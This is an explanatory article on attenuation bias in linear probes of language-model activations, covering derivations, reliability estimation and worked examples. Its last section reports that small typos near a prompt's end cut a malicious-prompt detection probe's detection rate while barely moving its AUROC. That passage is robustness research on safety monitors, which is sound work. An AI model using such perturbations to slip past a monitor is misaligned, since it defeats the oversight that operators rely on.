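# Attenuation bias in linear probes and the regression methods that correct it

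## Linear probes as measuring instruments, and what noise does to a slope

A linear probe is a simple statistical model that predicts a concept from the numbers a neural network computes internally. For example, a probe on a language model might predict whether the sentence the model is processing is true, or how confident the model is in an answer. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights to examples with known answers.

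Those numbers vary for many reasons besides the concept, such as topic, wording and sentence length. For a truth probe, all of that is noise, and noise in the input of a regression makes slope estimates less precise and, on average, too close to zero. Statisticians call this attenuation bias, or regression dilution. Psychologists have corrected for it since 1904, and other fields have developed their own corrections. Few studies of language-model probes apply any of them, so much of what we can say about the bias in probes comes from algebra or other fields, and little comes from measurements on probes themselves.

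### What a probe reads

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs a new one. A language model first splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer then computes one list per token, called the activation, h. In a large model, h has thousands of entries and a probe assigns a weight to each, but a single entry is enough to show where the bias comes from.

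In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks, and compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points. They trained the probes separately from the network, so the probes did not change it. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of the validation images. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% after the sixteenth block of layers.

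For language models, a good example is the truth probe of Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*. They ran short, plainly true or false statements through Meta's LLaMA-2 language models, such as statements placing a city in a country or the claim that sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. To choose which position to read activations from, they took two prompts that differed in one city name, which made the last statement true in one prompt and false in the other. They then swapped activations between the prompts, one position at a time, and measured how much each swap changed the model's true-or-false answer. Swaps at the end of the statement, including its full stop, affected the answer, so they read the activation over the full stop, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

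Marks and Tegmark's simplest probe needs no optimisation. Its weights are the average activations of the true statements minus those of the false ones, and a new statement's score is the weighted sum of its activations. They also fitted probes by logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no label. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy, whatever the fitting method. This is decent evidence that the probes detect something general, but the statements were all uncontroversial, so the data can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) have since used a one-layer toy model to show how a truth direction could arise. If true statements tend to appear next to other true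 statements in the training text, separating true from false helps the model predict what comes next.

The noise is visible in the same experiments. When Marks and Tegmark read the activation over the last word instead of over the full stop, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected which word it was. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

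### Detecting a case, measuring an amount

People use probe scores for two rather different jobs, and attenuation matters much more for one than for the other.

The first job is detection: flag the false statements and let the rest through. All that matters here is whether the scores put the cases in the right order. The usual yardstick is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a true statement with a false one, and the true one scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Now halve all six scores. The AUROC is still 0.89. (Noise does lower the AUROC, because it shuffles the order. But the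 shrinkage that comes with the noise is a change of scale, and the AUROC ignores scale.)

The second use of a probe is measurement. A probe can predict a number as well as a label; *LPASS* (2025), a study of probes on models that look for security flaws in code, gives the number of lines in a piece of code as an example. A truth probe can also be used to measure how much higher a claim scores after the model has read evidence for it, and whether that shift is larger than the one in another model. Halving all the scores would halve the measured shift but leave the AUROC unchanged, so a good AUROC does not show that the size of the shift is right.

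For measurement, the more useful metric is reliability, ρ, which is the share of a score's variance that comes from the concept value rather than noise. If differences in the concept contribute a variance of 4 and noise contributes 1, then ρ = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

### One noisy predictor

Take a single entry of the activation and suppose that

y = βx* + ε

x = x* + u

Here x* is the part of the entry that carries the concept, y is the quantity to predict, β is the true slope of y on x*, and ε is everything else that affects y. We don't observe x*, only x, which is x* plus noise u. We centre each variable on its mean so that the intercept drops out.

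Least squares picks the slope that makes the squared errors in predicting y from x as small as possible. In a large sample that slope is cov(x, y)/var(x), the covariance of the two variables over the variance of the predictor. Substitute the two equations into the numerator:

cov(x, y) = cov(x* + u, βx* + ε) = β·var(x*)

The other terms vanish because u has nothing to do with x* or with ε, and ε has nothing to do with x*. So the noise disappears from the numerator. It stays in the denominator:

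var(x) = var(x*) + var(u)

Least squares therefore tends to λβ, where

λ = var(x*) / (var(x*) + var(u))

Sørensen (2025), in *Bias of the OLS estimator when the regressor is measured with error*, a short econometrics teaching note, derives the same result from sample sums and the law of large numbers. λ is the reliability of x, since it is the share of the variance of x that comes from x*. Fontanari and Santos (2026), in *The Same Problem by Different Names*, write the result as fitted slope equals true slope times reliability.

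Noise in x flattens the fitted line. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) illustrates this with points on the line y = 2x, each shifted sideways at random. The cloud gets wider but no taller, so the best line for predicting y from the observed x is flatter. Among the cases with the highest observed x, some are there because x* is high and others because u happened to be large. Their true values are therefore less extreme on average than their observed values, and y follows the true values. Fontanari and Santos point out that this is the same effect as regression to the mean in medicine, where patients picked for very high blood pressure on Monday have a lower average on Tuesday without any treatment.

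How bad is it? Dividing through by var(x*) gives λ = 1/(1 + 1/SNR²), where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the standard deviation of x* over that of u. At an SNR of 10, λ is 0.99 and the bias is negligible for most purposes. At 3 it is 0.90. At 1, with as much noise as signal, it is 0.50 and half the slope is gone. (Some fields define the SNR as a ratio of variances. On that convention an SNR of 10 gives 0.91.)

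These three values come from *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2025), which analyzes how astronomers infer the properties of stars from their spectra. Astronomers would give these spectra signal-to-noise ratios of 100, 30 and 10, which make the measurements seem more reliable than they are for this purpose. The brightness at a given wavelength differs between stars by only about 10%, and λ depends on the noise relative to that spread. A probe's reliability likewise depends on both the probe and the data set. If one halves the spread of the true values, say by testing only on similar statements, an SNR of 3 becomes 1.5 and λ drops from 0.90 to 0.69, even though the network and its noise haven't changed.

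The slope λβ is the best one for predicting y from the noisy x. The textbook chapter *Errors in Predictors* notes that prediction suffers less than estimation because new cases come with the same noise, which the fitted line already allows for. The slope is wrong only as an estimate of β, the change in y per unit of x measured without noise.

### Why more data does not help

λ does not depend on the number of examples, so a larger sample brings the fitted slope closer to λβ rather than to the true slope β. Suppose β is 1, and x*, u and ε are normal variables with variance 1 each. With 100 examples, the fitted slope is near 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.09. With 10,000, the slope is still near 0.50, but the standard error falls to about 0.009. Both 95% confidence intervals miss the true value, and the second is about a tenth as wide as the first.

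*Errors in Predictors* demonstrates the effect on artificial data with 50 points, a true slope of 1, and a predictor spread evenly between 0 and 10. The fitted slope was 0.97 without noise in the predictor, 0.88 with noise of standard deviation 1, and 0.44 with noise of standard deviation 5. The last estimate was high by chance. Over a thousand repetitions at that noise level, the slope averaged 0.258, compared with the 0.25 that the formula predicts, and the largest was 0.49.

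Charles Spearman encountered the problem in correlations. His 1904 paper split an observed score into a true score and an error and, as Revelle (2014) recounts in *Charles Spearman*, introduced both reliability and a correction for the lack of it. Earlier studies had found little connection between simple mental tests and intelligence, which Spearman argued was due more to poor measurement than to a weak connection. Spearman (1910) repeated that a longer series of measurements does not remove the distortion. Yule likewise warns in his textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* that "no mere increase in the number of observations" can lessen the gap between the observed and the true correlation. For slopes, Ting credits Fuller's 1987 book on measurement error with the comprehensive treatment. Epidemiologists took up the theory around 1990. Regression that allows for noise in its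 predictors is generally called errors-in-variables regression.

### Noise in y is a different matter

Suppose now that the noise is in the outcome: someone records y + v instead of y, where v is random and unrelated to everything else. The numerator of the slope becomes cov(x, y + v), and since cov(x, v) is zero it hasn't changed. The denominator contains only x. So the slope stays where it was, and v simply joins ε as extra scatter around the line. In the example with 100 points, raising the variance of ε from 1 to 4 raises the standard error from about 0.09 to 0.15 and leaves the expected slope at 0.50. This kind of damage more data does repair: in Ting's formula for the variance of the fitted slope, the noise in y sits in the numerator and the sample size in the denominator. (Correlations have no such asymmetry. They divide by the spread of both variables, so noise on either side lowers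 them.)

In a probe, the activation is the predictor and the concept label is the outcome, so noise in the activation biases the slope. Regressing the activation on the label avoids this bias because the noise is then in the outcome. The difference-in-means probe of Marks and Tegmark does this in effect. It subtracts the average activation of false statements from that of true ones, which amounts to regressing each entry of the activation on a 0/1 label. Noise makes those averages less precise but doesn't shrink the expected difference between them.

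### What "classical" error assumes

All of this assumes that u is classical measurement error, meaning that it has a mean of zero and is unrelated to both the true value x* and the outcome's error ε.

The first assumption is the least delicate. A constant offset in x moves the intercept and leaves the slope alone.

The second matters more. If the noise varies together with the true value, the factor in front of β becomes, in the version that *Errors in Predictors* gives,

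(var(x*) + cov(x*, u)) / (var(x*) + var(u) + 2cov(x*, u))

and this need not lie below 1. With var(x*) = 1, var(u) = 0.25 and a covariance of −0.4 it is 0.6/0.45, or 1.33, and the fitted slope is a third too *large*. When the covariance equals −var(u) the factor is exactly 1 and there is no bias at all. Statisticians know that case as Berkson error. It arises when the recorded value is something like a group average and the individual true values scatter around it.

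If the third assumption fails, the slope gains an extra term, cov(u, ε)/var(x), which can have either sign.

Noise in y must also be classical to avoid biasing the slope, and noise in true/false labels can't be. A true 1 can only be mislabeled as 0, and a true 0 only as 1, so the error depends on the true value. If an annotator flips 5% of the labels in each class, the average recorded label differs by 0.90 between the classes instead of 1, and a least-squares slope shrinks by 10% even with noise-free activations.

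The second assumption is the main concern for probes. Marks and Tegmark found that in their statements about Spanish vocabulary, truth and the probability that LLaMA-2 gives to the text correlate at 0.95. When the same statements are negated with "not", the correlation is −0.89. If part of an activation tracks how probable the text is, that part is noise for a truth probe, but it rises with truth in the first data set and falls with it in the second. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish probable from improbable text, then used them to classify statements as true or false. The probes did well on the plain Spanish statements and worse than chance on data sets where truth and probability were negatively correlated.

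## How activation noise shrinks a probe's scores

A probe takes thousands of activation entries as input, and the noise is often correlated across entries. The result for a single noisy predictor still holds almost unchanged. Among cases with concept value z, a least-squares probe's average score is ρz rather than z, where ρ is the reliability of the score.

### The least-squares weights

Write the activation as

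h = a z + e

The concept value z is one number per case, with mean zero and variance σ_z². The activation h is a list of numbers, with each entry's mean subtracted. The encoding direction a lists how much each entry of h changes, on average, when z rises by one unit. The noise e is the remaining variation in h, and it has mean zero and is uncorrelated with z. The covariance matrix Σ of e has the noise variance of each entry on its diagonal and the noise covariances between entries elsewhere.

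The probe's score is the weighted sum wᵀh. As with one predictor, the least-squares solution is a covariance over a variance, except that a matrix inverse replaces the division:

w = Var(h)⁻¹ cov(h, z)

The noise drops out of the covariance, which is σ_z²a. It stays in the variance, which is σ_z²aaᵀ + Σ, where aaᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of a. So w has to satisfy

(σ_z²aaᵀ + Σ) w = σ_z²a

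Try w = Σ⁻¹a. The second term on the left gives ΣΣ⁻¹a = a. The first gives σ_z²a(aᵀΣ⁻¹a) = σ_z²q a, where q = aᵀΣ⁻¹a is a single number. Together they make (1 + σ_z²q)a, which is the right-hand side except for a constant factor. Fixing the factor gives

w = σ_z²Σ⁻¹a / (1 + σ_z²q)

Σ⁻¹a sets the direction of the weights. If the noise is uncorrelated across entries, Σ⁻¹ divides each entry of a by that entry's noise variance, so noisy entries count for less. If the noise is correlated, the weights can also cancel some of it. For example, if one entry rises with both truth and topic and another rises with topic alone, the second gets a negative weight, which subtracts the topic's effect from the score.

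The signal strength q is the squared signal-to-noise ratio, per unit of z, of the best weighted sum of the entries.

Now put h = az + e into the score:

wᵀh = (wᵀa) z + wᵀe

The last term averages zero at every z. The coefficient of z is

wᵀa = σ_z²q / (1 + σ_z²q) = ρ

which is below 1 whenever there is noise in the way. This ρ is also the reliability. The concept contributes ρ²σ_z² to the variance of the score and the noise contributes wᵀΣw, which works out as ρ(1 − ρ)σ_z². The total is ρσ_z², so the concept's share is ρ. With a single entry, ρ is the λ that multiplied the slope in the one-predictor case.

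Psychologists use the same formula to estimate a trait from answers to several test questions. Song and Hong (2026), in *Recovering Nonlinear Functions of Latent Variables*, write the least-squares score of a trait with variance 1 as ρ times the trait, plus noise with variance ρ(1 − ρ). Their ρ is defined as above, with the question loadings in place of a and the questions' error variances in place of Σ.

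Dividing the shrunken score by ρ gives the unshrunk score, aᵀΣ⁻¹h/q, which psychologists call the Bartlett score. Its average at a given z is z, and its noise has variance 1/q. The formula doesn't contain σ_z², so the score doesn't depend on how widely the concept varied in the training data.

### A worked example

Suppose z is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, equally often, so σ_z² = 1. The activation has two entries, with a = (1, 1) and independent noise of variance 2 in each entry. Then Σ⁻¹a = (0.5, 0.5) and q = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The reliability is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and the probe's weights are (0.25, 0.25).

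True statements have average activation (1, 1), so their average score is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The average score for false statements is −0.5. The average scores are therefore 1 apart, while the true gap between the classes is 2.

The noise in the score has variance 0.25² × (2 + 2) = 0.25. The score for a true statement is also too low by 0.5 on average, so its mean squared error is 0.5² + 0.25 = 0.5. Doubling the weights to (0.5, 0.5) undoes the shrinkage and gives the correct class averages of +1 and −1, but it raises the noise variance to 0.5² × (2 + 2) = 1. The mean squared error is then 1, the same as guessing 0 every time.

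Shrinking a probe's score improves the estimate for a single statement by allowing for regression to the mean, but it makes the average over many statements less accurate, because averaging reduces noise and leaves the bias from shrinking unchanged. Over n true statements, the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25/n for the average shrunken score and 1/n for the average unshrunk score. The two errors are equal at n = 3, and at n = 100 they are 0.2525 and 0.01. The unshrunk score is therefore the better choice for reporting the gap between two groups, since shrinking halves that gap.

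The shrinkage also depends on the proportion of true statements in the training set. If only 10% are true, σ_z² falls from 1 to 0.36 and ρ falls from 0.5 to 0.26, so the gap between the class averages is about 0.53 instead of 1.

### Does the noise average out over thousands of entries?

In a large model, many entries carry the concept. Whether this brings ρ close to 1 depends on how the noise is shared between those entries.

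Suppose each of p entries rises by 1 when z rises by 1, with independent noise of variance 1. Then the signal strength q equals p, and if σ_z² = 1, a thousand entries give a ρ of 0.999. If we add another source of noise, also of variance 1, that moves all the entries together, q becomes p/(1 + p). This is always below 1, so ρ stays below 0.5 however many entries there are. The shared noise moves the entries in the same pattern as the concept, so no choice of weights can separate the two.

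Ting simulated both situations with stars. In an idealised case with one hidden quantity driving every input and independent noise, the attenuation factor rose from 0.13 with one input to 0.97 with a hundred. He then estimated a star's iron content from its brightness at a hundred wavelengths, with 1% noise. The factor was 0.998 when all the stars had the same temperature, 0.97 when temperatures varied by up to 500 kelvin either way, and 0.81 when they varied by up to 2,000. Temperature changes the brightness at many wavelengths at once, much as topic or wording might change many entries of an activation.

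Some measurements from language models can be converted into ρ. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) probed six models for gender, race, religion and age, using sentences that differ only in a marker such as "man" or "woman". They estimated s, the distance between the two class averages in units of the noise along the best direction. When z = ±1, s = 2√q, so ρ = s²/(s² + 4).

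On sentences built from templates, s ran from 8.3 to 39.8, which makes ρ at least 0.94. When a language model had paraphrased the sentences into more natural text, s fell in all twelve comparisons. The lowest value was 2.8, for gender in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and it corresponds to a ρ of 0.66. The AUROC there was still 0.984. So a probe can order the cases almost perfectly while a least-squares score misses a third of the gap between the classes. (These are generous conditions, since every sentence names the group outright.)

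The converted value of ρ is accurate only if the estimate of s is accurate. In a test on pure noise, with 768 entries and 300 examples, the obvious estimate of s was 3.24, which would mean a ρ of 0.72. The true value of s was 0. Hai and Li's own figures come from a method that estimates the class difference on separate halves of the data. On the same test, this method gave an estimate of 0.50 for s, or a ρ of 0.06.

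### What other probes report

Other ways to fit a probe put its scores on different scales than least squares does. Here are the scores each method would give in the two-entry example with unlimited training data.

| Score | Formula | Average when z = +1 | Average when z = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (shrunken) | 0.25(h₁ + h₂) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unshrunk | 0.5(h₁ + h₂) | 1 | −1 |
| Least squares with a ridge penalty of 4 | 0.125(h₁ + h₂) | 0.25 | −0.25 |
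| Logistic regression, log-odds | h₁ + h₂ | 2 | −2 |
| Logistic regression, probability | logistic function of h₁ + h₂ | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Difference of means, raw | 2(h₁ + h₂) | 4 | −4 |
| Difference of means, length 1 | 0.71(h₁ + h₂) | 1.41 | −1.41 |

The logistic rows assume normal noise. All seven scores put the cases in the same order, so they have the same AUROC, 0.92. All except the probability, which is a nonlinear function of the others, also have the same reliability. But the slope on z, meaning the change in the average score per unit of z, ranges from 0.25 to 4. This slope equals the reliability only for unpenalised least squares. To put any other linear score on the scale of z, one has to divide it by its own slope.

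Logistic regression gives log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "true" to the probability of "false". With normal noise, the same Σ in both classes and equal numbers of each, the log-odds are 2aᵀΣ⁻¹h, or 2q times the unshrunk score. They measure the strength of the evidence, so noise affects them differently from a least-squares score. If the noise variance doubles and q drops from 20 to 10, the least-squares ρ falls only from 0.95 to 0.91, while the average log-odds halve. A fall in log-odds between two layers may therefore mean only that the second layer is noisier.

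Converting the scores to probabilities brings back a familiar kind of shrinkage. A noiseless readout would give 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, but in the example the average probabilities are 0.78 and 0.22.

In practice, with thousands of activation entries and a few hundred examples, some direction usually separates the training classes perfectly. Marks and Tegmark point out that logistic regression then converges to the direction with the widest margin between the classes. Longer weights always fit separable data better, so the penalty on large weights determines their scale. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), for example, fits a penalised logistic probe for whether a model's answer is correct. Hai and Li found that with the penalty setting held fixed, their logistic probes in effect used longer weights on smaller samples. Raw log-odds from two such probes are therefore hard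 to compare without checking the scale.

**Difference of means.** When z = ±1, these weights average 2a, with no attenuation, but the resulting score is in squared activation units and has no natural scale. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) feeds the raw weighted sum into the logistic function and calls a sentence grammatical if the result is above 0.5. This works for classifying sentences, but the result can be badly wrong as a probability. In the example, the raw sum is twice the correct log-odds. *One Bias After Another* (2026) rescales the weights to length 1, which suits its purpose of removing a direction from the activations but still doesn't put the score in units of the concept.

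Marks and Tegmark also use a version that multiplies the difference by Σ⁻¹. This is linear discriminant analysis, and under the assumptions above, its score is exactly the log-odds.

Probe scores from different models lack a common scale. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) scored toxicity with linear probes in two models. The average score was 102.52 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.43 in Llama-3.2-1B. Disabling the features that fed only the probe lowered these scores by 61.24 and 0.53, respectively. The first drop is over a hundred times larger in raw units, but it is 60% of the original score, while the second is more than 100%. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference in magnitude to scale.

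Scaling a difference-of-means probe so that the class averages score +1 and −1 gives an unshrunk score, but only if those averages come from new data. This score is noisier than the Bartlett score unless the noise is equal and independent across entries. Suppose the activations have 4,000 entries with independent noise of variance 1, there are 100 training examples per class, and the true squared distance between the class means is 80. The noise in the two training averages adds another 4,000 × (1/100 + 1/100) = 80 to the squared distance on average, doubling it. A probe scaled to ±1 on its training data would then average only about ±0.5 on new data. Unlike attenuation, this shrinkage goes away with more training data.

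Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, fitted probes of this kind to 25 language models to predict words' base forms and grammatical features. The penalty adds a constant k to every diagonal entry of Var(h), as would extra independent noise of variance k in each entry of h. The average score at a given z is therefore still a fraction of z, but the formula for that fraction now has Σ + kI in place of Σ, where I is the identity matrix, and the fraction is always smaller. Errors-in-variables regression does the opposite and subtracts the noise variance from Var(h). Li and Subramani reported accuracy, which doesn't depend on the overall scale of the scores.

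### Why recalibration does not undo the shrinkage

Calibrating the probe is a natural response to this shrinkage, but it can leave the scores biased. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) calibrates one of its truth probes with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from scores to probabilities. If the fit is good, 80% of the statements that score 0.8 after calibration are true.

A probe's score can be unbiased among statements with the same score but biased among statements with the same true value z. For example, suppose a probe scores 100 true and 100 false statements, giving 0.8 to half of the 200 and 0.2 to the other half. If 80 of the 100 statements at 0.8 are true, and 20 of the 100 at 0.2 are, the probe is perfectly calibrated. But the true statements' average score is (80 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2)/100 = 0.68 and the false statements' is 0.32, a gap of only 0.36 where the labels differ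 by 1.

This happens with every calibrated score that isn't perfect. Let s now stand for the score, centred like z. Calibration means that the average of z at a given s is s, so regressing z on s gives a slope of 1:

cov(s, z) / var(s) = 1

Regressing s on z has the same covariance on top but divides by the variance of z:

cov(s, z) / σ_z² = var(s) / σ_z²

A calibrated score varies less than what it predicts, so this second slope is below 1. For the least-squares score, the slope is ρ. In the example with 200 statements, it is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, which is the gap we found.

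By contrast, the average unshrunk score at a given z is z. But Song and Hong show that, for normally distributed traits, the average z at a given unshrunk score is only ρ times that score. A noisy score can't have a slope of 1 both when it is regressed on z and when z is regressed on it.

The unshrunk score has classical error, which is uncorrelated with z, but the shrunken score's error correlates with z because the score is too low when z is high and too high when z is low. *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* (2026) prefers Bartlett scores partly for this reason, and notes that least-squares scores need a different correction.

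One can find the second slope without knowing a or Σ. In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) worked with satellite-based predictions of household wealth, which vary less than the true values. They regress the predictions on the true values in held-out data, then subtract the intercept from each prediction and divide by the slope. The same method would work for any linear score in the table above, provided the held-out labels are accurate and the slope is the same in the cases where one uses the probe. *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis* (2026) questions whether the slope stays the same for treatment effects. Predictions may track differences between places better or worse than they track the change a treatment causes in one place, so a slope fitted to differences between places may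 not correct estimates of treatment effects.

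## Deciding what counts as noise and measuring it

Correcting for attenuation requires an estimate of the reliability ρ or the noise covariance Σ. With a blood-pressure cuff, one can estimate these by measuring the same patient twice and comparing the readings. This doesn't work for a probe, because a language model computes nearly the same activation every time it reads the same text.

The small differences that remain come from rounding, which depends on the number format and on how many texts the hardware processes at once (the batch size). In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes for sentiment and spam on three language models, then varied the number format and batch size. When the probes were applied to the prompt, only 0.076% of their classifications changed. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size alone changed none of 201,960 classifications.

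Rounding matters more once the model starts generating text, because it can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks. In a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size led to a different token in 25% of cases by the twentieth token. The probe's verdict changed in 12.9% of cases where the tokens differed, compared with 0.12–0.15% where they matched. Most of this instability comes from applying the probe to different text.

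It is more useful to define noise as the variation between inputs that the user considers equivalent than as the variation between repeated readings of one prompt. Under the narrower definition, ρ would be close to 1 for most probes, leaving little to correct. Psychologists call the agreement between repeated tests test-retest reliability, and the agreement between equivalent versions of a test parallel-forms reliability. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies parallel-forms reliability to language models by giving them prompts that differ in wording but not in meaning.

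### Which variation to ignore

What counts as equivalent depends on how one will use the scores.

| Source of variation | How to create variants | When to leave it out of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Paraphrase the item | All future items have one fixed wording |
| Template | Put the item into several prompt formats | One format serves for everything |
| Token position | Read the activation at several tokens | The position never changes |
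| Pooling | Average over different sets of tokens | The averaging rule never changes |
| Typing errors | Add typos | Software writes all the inputs |
| Numerical precision | Change the batch size or number format | One fixed setup runs the model |
| Other features in the same entries | Compare different items with the same concept value | Those features are part of what one wants to measure |

The last row is the hardest to classify. If the concept is truth, any difference in score between two true statements is noise. But if the concept is the model's confidence in each statement, some of that difference may be what one wants to measure.

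### Splitting the variance

We can estimate ρ by writing several variants of each item, scoring them all, and splitting the variance of the scores into between-item and within-item parts. The items should resemble the ones the probe will score and should not have been used to train it.

A language model can write the variants. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how much automatic scores for explanations of network features vary, prompts a model for three paraphrases of each description with the instruction to "vary only vocabulary and sentence structure". *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests truth probes with typos, punctuation noise and unusual word order. It also negates statements, but negation flips the truth value, so a negated statement is a new item, not a variant. If a variant accidentally changes the concept value, the method counts a real difference as noise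 and underestimates ρ.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. A probe scores four statements in two wordings each.

| Statement | Label | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | True | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| B | True | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | False | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| D | False | −7 | −5 | −6 |

**Wording.** The two scores for each statement differ by 2, so their sample variance is 2²/2 = 2.

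**Statement.** The true statements have averages of 6 and 2, so their variance is 4²/2 = 8. The false statements have the same variance. Each average covers two wordings, so it still contains half the wording variance, or 1. Subtracting this from 8 leaves a variance of 7 for stable differences between statements with the same label.

We estimate truth's contribution from the class averages, which are +4 and −4. Half the gap between them is 4, and its square is 16. Each average rests on two statements and has a variance of 8/2 = 4, which adds (4 + 4)/4 = 2 to the squared half-gap on average. Subtracting that 2 gives an estimate of 14.

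The total is 14 + 7 + 2 = 23. If only wording is noise, ρ = 21/23 = 0.91. If differences between equally true statements are noise too, ρ = 14/23 = 0.61. The probe and its scores are the same in both cases. (Four statements are far too few for a real estimate. With 200 pairs of wordings and normal noise, the standard error of the wording variance is about 10% of its value.)

Without labels, one can still separate wording from everything else. With k variants per item, let W be the average variance within items and B the variance of the item averages. Then

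ρ = (B − W/k) / (B − W/k + W)

This is the intraclass correlation, which *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses to separate stable differences between features from noise within them. In the example it gives 0.93, while the other method gives 0.91, because there are so few statements.

When the labels are accurate and there are many items, the stricter version of ρ equals the squared correlation between score and label. This assumes that all true statements have the same concept value. For a graded concept such as confidence, this method would count real differences as noise, so using variants is better.

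### Estimating the noise covariance

The same variants give an estimate of Σ. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are the activations for two wordings of one statement. The concept's contribution az is the same in both, so it cancels in the difference d = h₁ − h₂, as does everything else the wordings share. If the noise in the two wordings is independent, the covariance of d is 2Σ. With n statements, the estimate is therefore

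Σ̂ = (1/2n) × (the sum of ddᵀ over all statements)

Suppose the activations in the example have two entries, and the score is their sum. Let the differences between wordings be (1, 1) for A, (−1, −1) for B, (2, 0) for C and (0, −2) for D. The squares of the first entry add up to 1 + 1 + 4 + 0 = 6, and dividing by 2 × 4 gives a noise variance of 0.75. The second entry has the same noise variance. The products of the two entries add up to 2, and dividing by 2 × 4 again gives a covariance of 0.25. The noise variance of the score is 0.75 + 0.75 + 2 × 0.25 = 2, which matches the wording variance in the table.

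This Σ̂ contains only wording noise. Counting topic as noise too requires the covariance of the activations around their class average, which Marks and Tegmark use as Σ in linear discriminant analysis.

In a real model, Σ is hard to estimate in full. If the activation vector has 4,000 entries, Σ has about 8 million distinct numbers, and an estimate from 500 differences has no inverse. Rescaling the scores is much easier because it needs only the noise variance of the score, which can be estimated directly from the score differences.

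If a probe's training and test sets come from the same collection of items, all variants of an item should go in the same set. *The Confidence Manifold* does this by grouping answers by question, which keeps paraphrases of training items out of the test set.

### Two measurements per item

With two scores per item, a simple formula gives the reliability. Write the scores as s₁ = t + u₁ and s₂ = t + u₂, where t is the part one wants to keep. Subtracting removes t. If the errors u₁ and u₂ are independent and have equal variance, the variance of the difference is twice the noise variance, so

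ρ = 1 − var(s₁ − s₂) / (2 var(s))

In the example, the differences are 2 or −2, with a variance of 4, and the total variance is 23. This gives 1 − 4/46 = 0.91, as before.

If one score is noisier than the other, each has its own reliability ρ. When both scores are on the same scale, the reliability of the first is cov(s₁, s₂)/var(s₁) and that of the second is cov(s₁, s₂)/var(s₂). If the variances are equal, both formulas reduce to the correlation between the scores.

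Independence is harder to ensure. Suppose t has variance 4, each score has its own noise of variance 1, and the two scores share a further error of variance 1. The true reliability is 4/6 = 0.67, but the shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the formula gives 1 − 2/12 = 0.83. Two probes that read the same activation share most of their noise in this way, so their agreement is a poor measure of how noisy the activation is.

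Espinal Maya (2026), in *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, applied the formula to ratings by language models rather than to probes. Two Claude models rated how much AI could help with 3,666 work tasks, and their ratings correlated at 0.76. On 114 tasks that GPT-4o-mini also rated, the Claude models' ratings correlated at 0.77 with each other but at only 0.41 and 0.31 with GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini may be a worse rater, but the Claude models may also share errors, in which case 0.76 overstates their reliability.

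Espinal Maya reports a reliability of 0.88, which doesn't follow from these correlations. For a correlation of r, the formula gives at most (1 + r²)/2, whatever the variances of the two ratings. The Claude ratings, averaged by occupation, correlated at 0.73, so their reliability under this formula is at most 0.77. The paper recommends using models from the same family as instruments (two measures of one quantity), but their higher agreement is a poor reason to do so if it comes from shared errors.

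### Typing errors

Typos are a good test case because people make them often and they rarely change what a message means. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how the activations of three language models change when a typo replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard.

At the mistyped token, the activation rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but its length barely changed. About ten tokens later, the effect was below 15% of its original size. Probes usually read the last token of the user's message, so the typo's distance from that token matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a typo ten tokens earlier rotated the activation at the last token by 4.7 degrees. Replacing a final question mark with a period rotated it by 7.9 degrees, and replacing it with a slash rotated it by 26.4 degrees. For comparison, the activations of two unrelated prompts were 34.6 degrees apart on average.

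David and colleagues then trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts, using 168,440 prompts from 29 data sets. They added an average of 3.3 small errors to each test prompt, mostly near its end. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

Unlike the classical noise in the formulas, these errors depend at least partly on the concept value. The scores of malicious prompts dropped below the threshold more often than those of harmless prompts rose above it, and moving the threshold couldn't restore the original performance. Comparing only the spread of the clean and mistyped scores would miss this dependence, so one should also compare their averages within each class.

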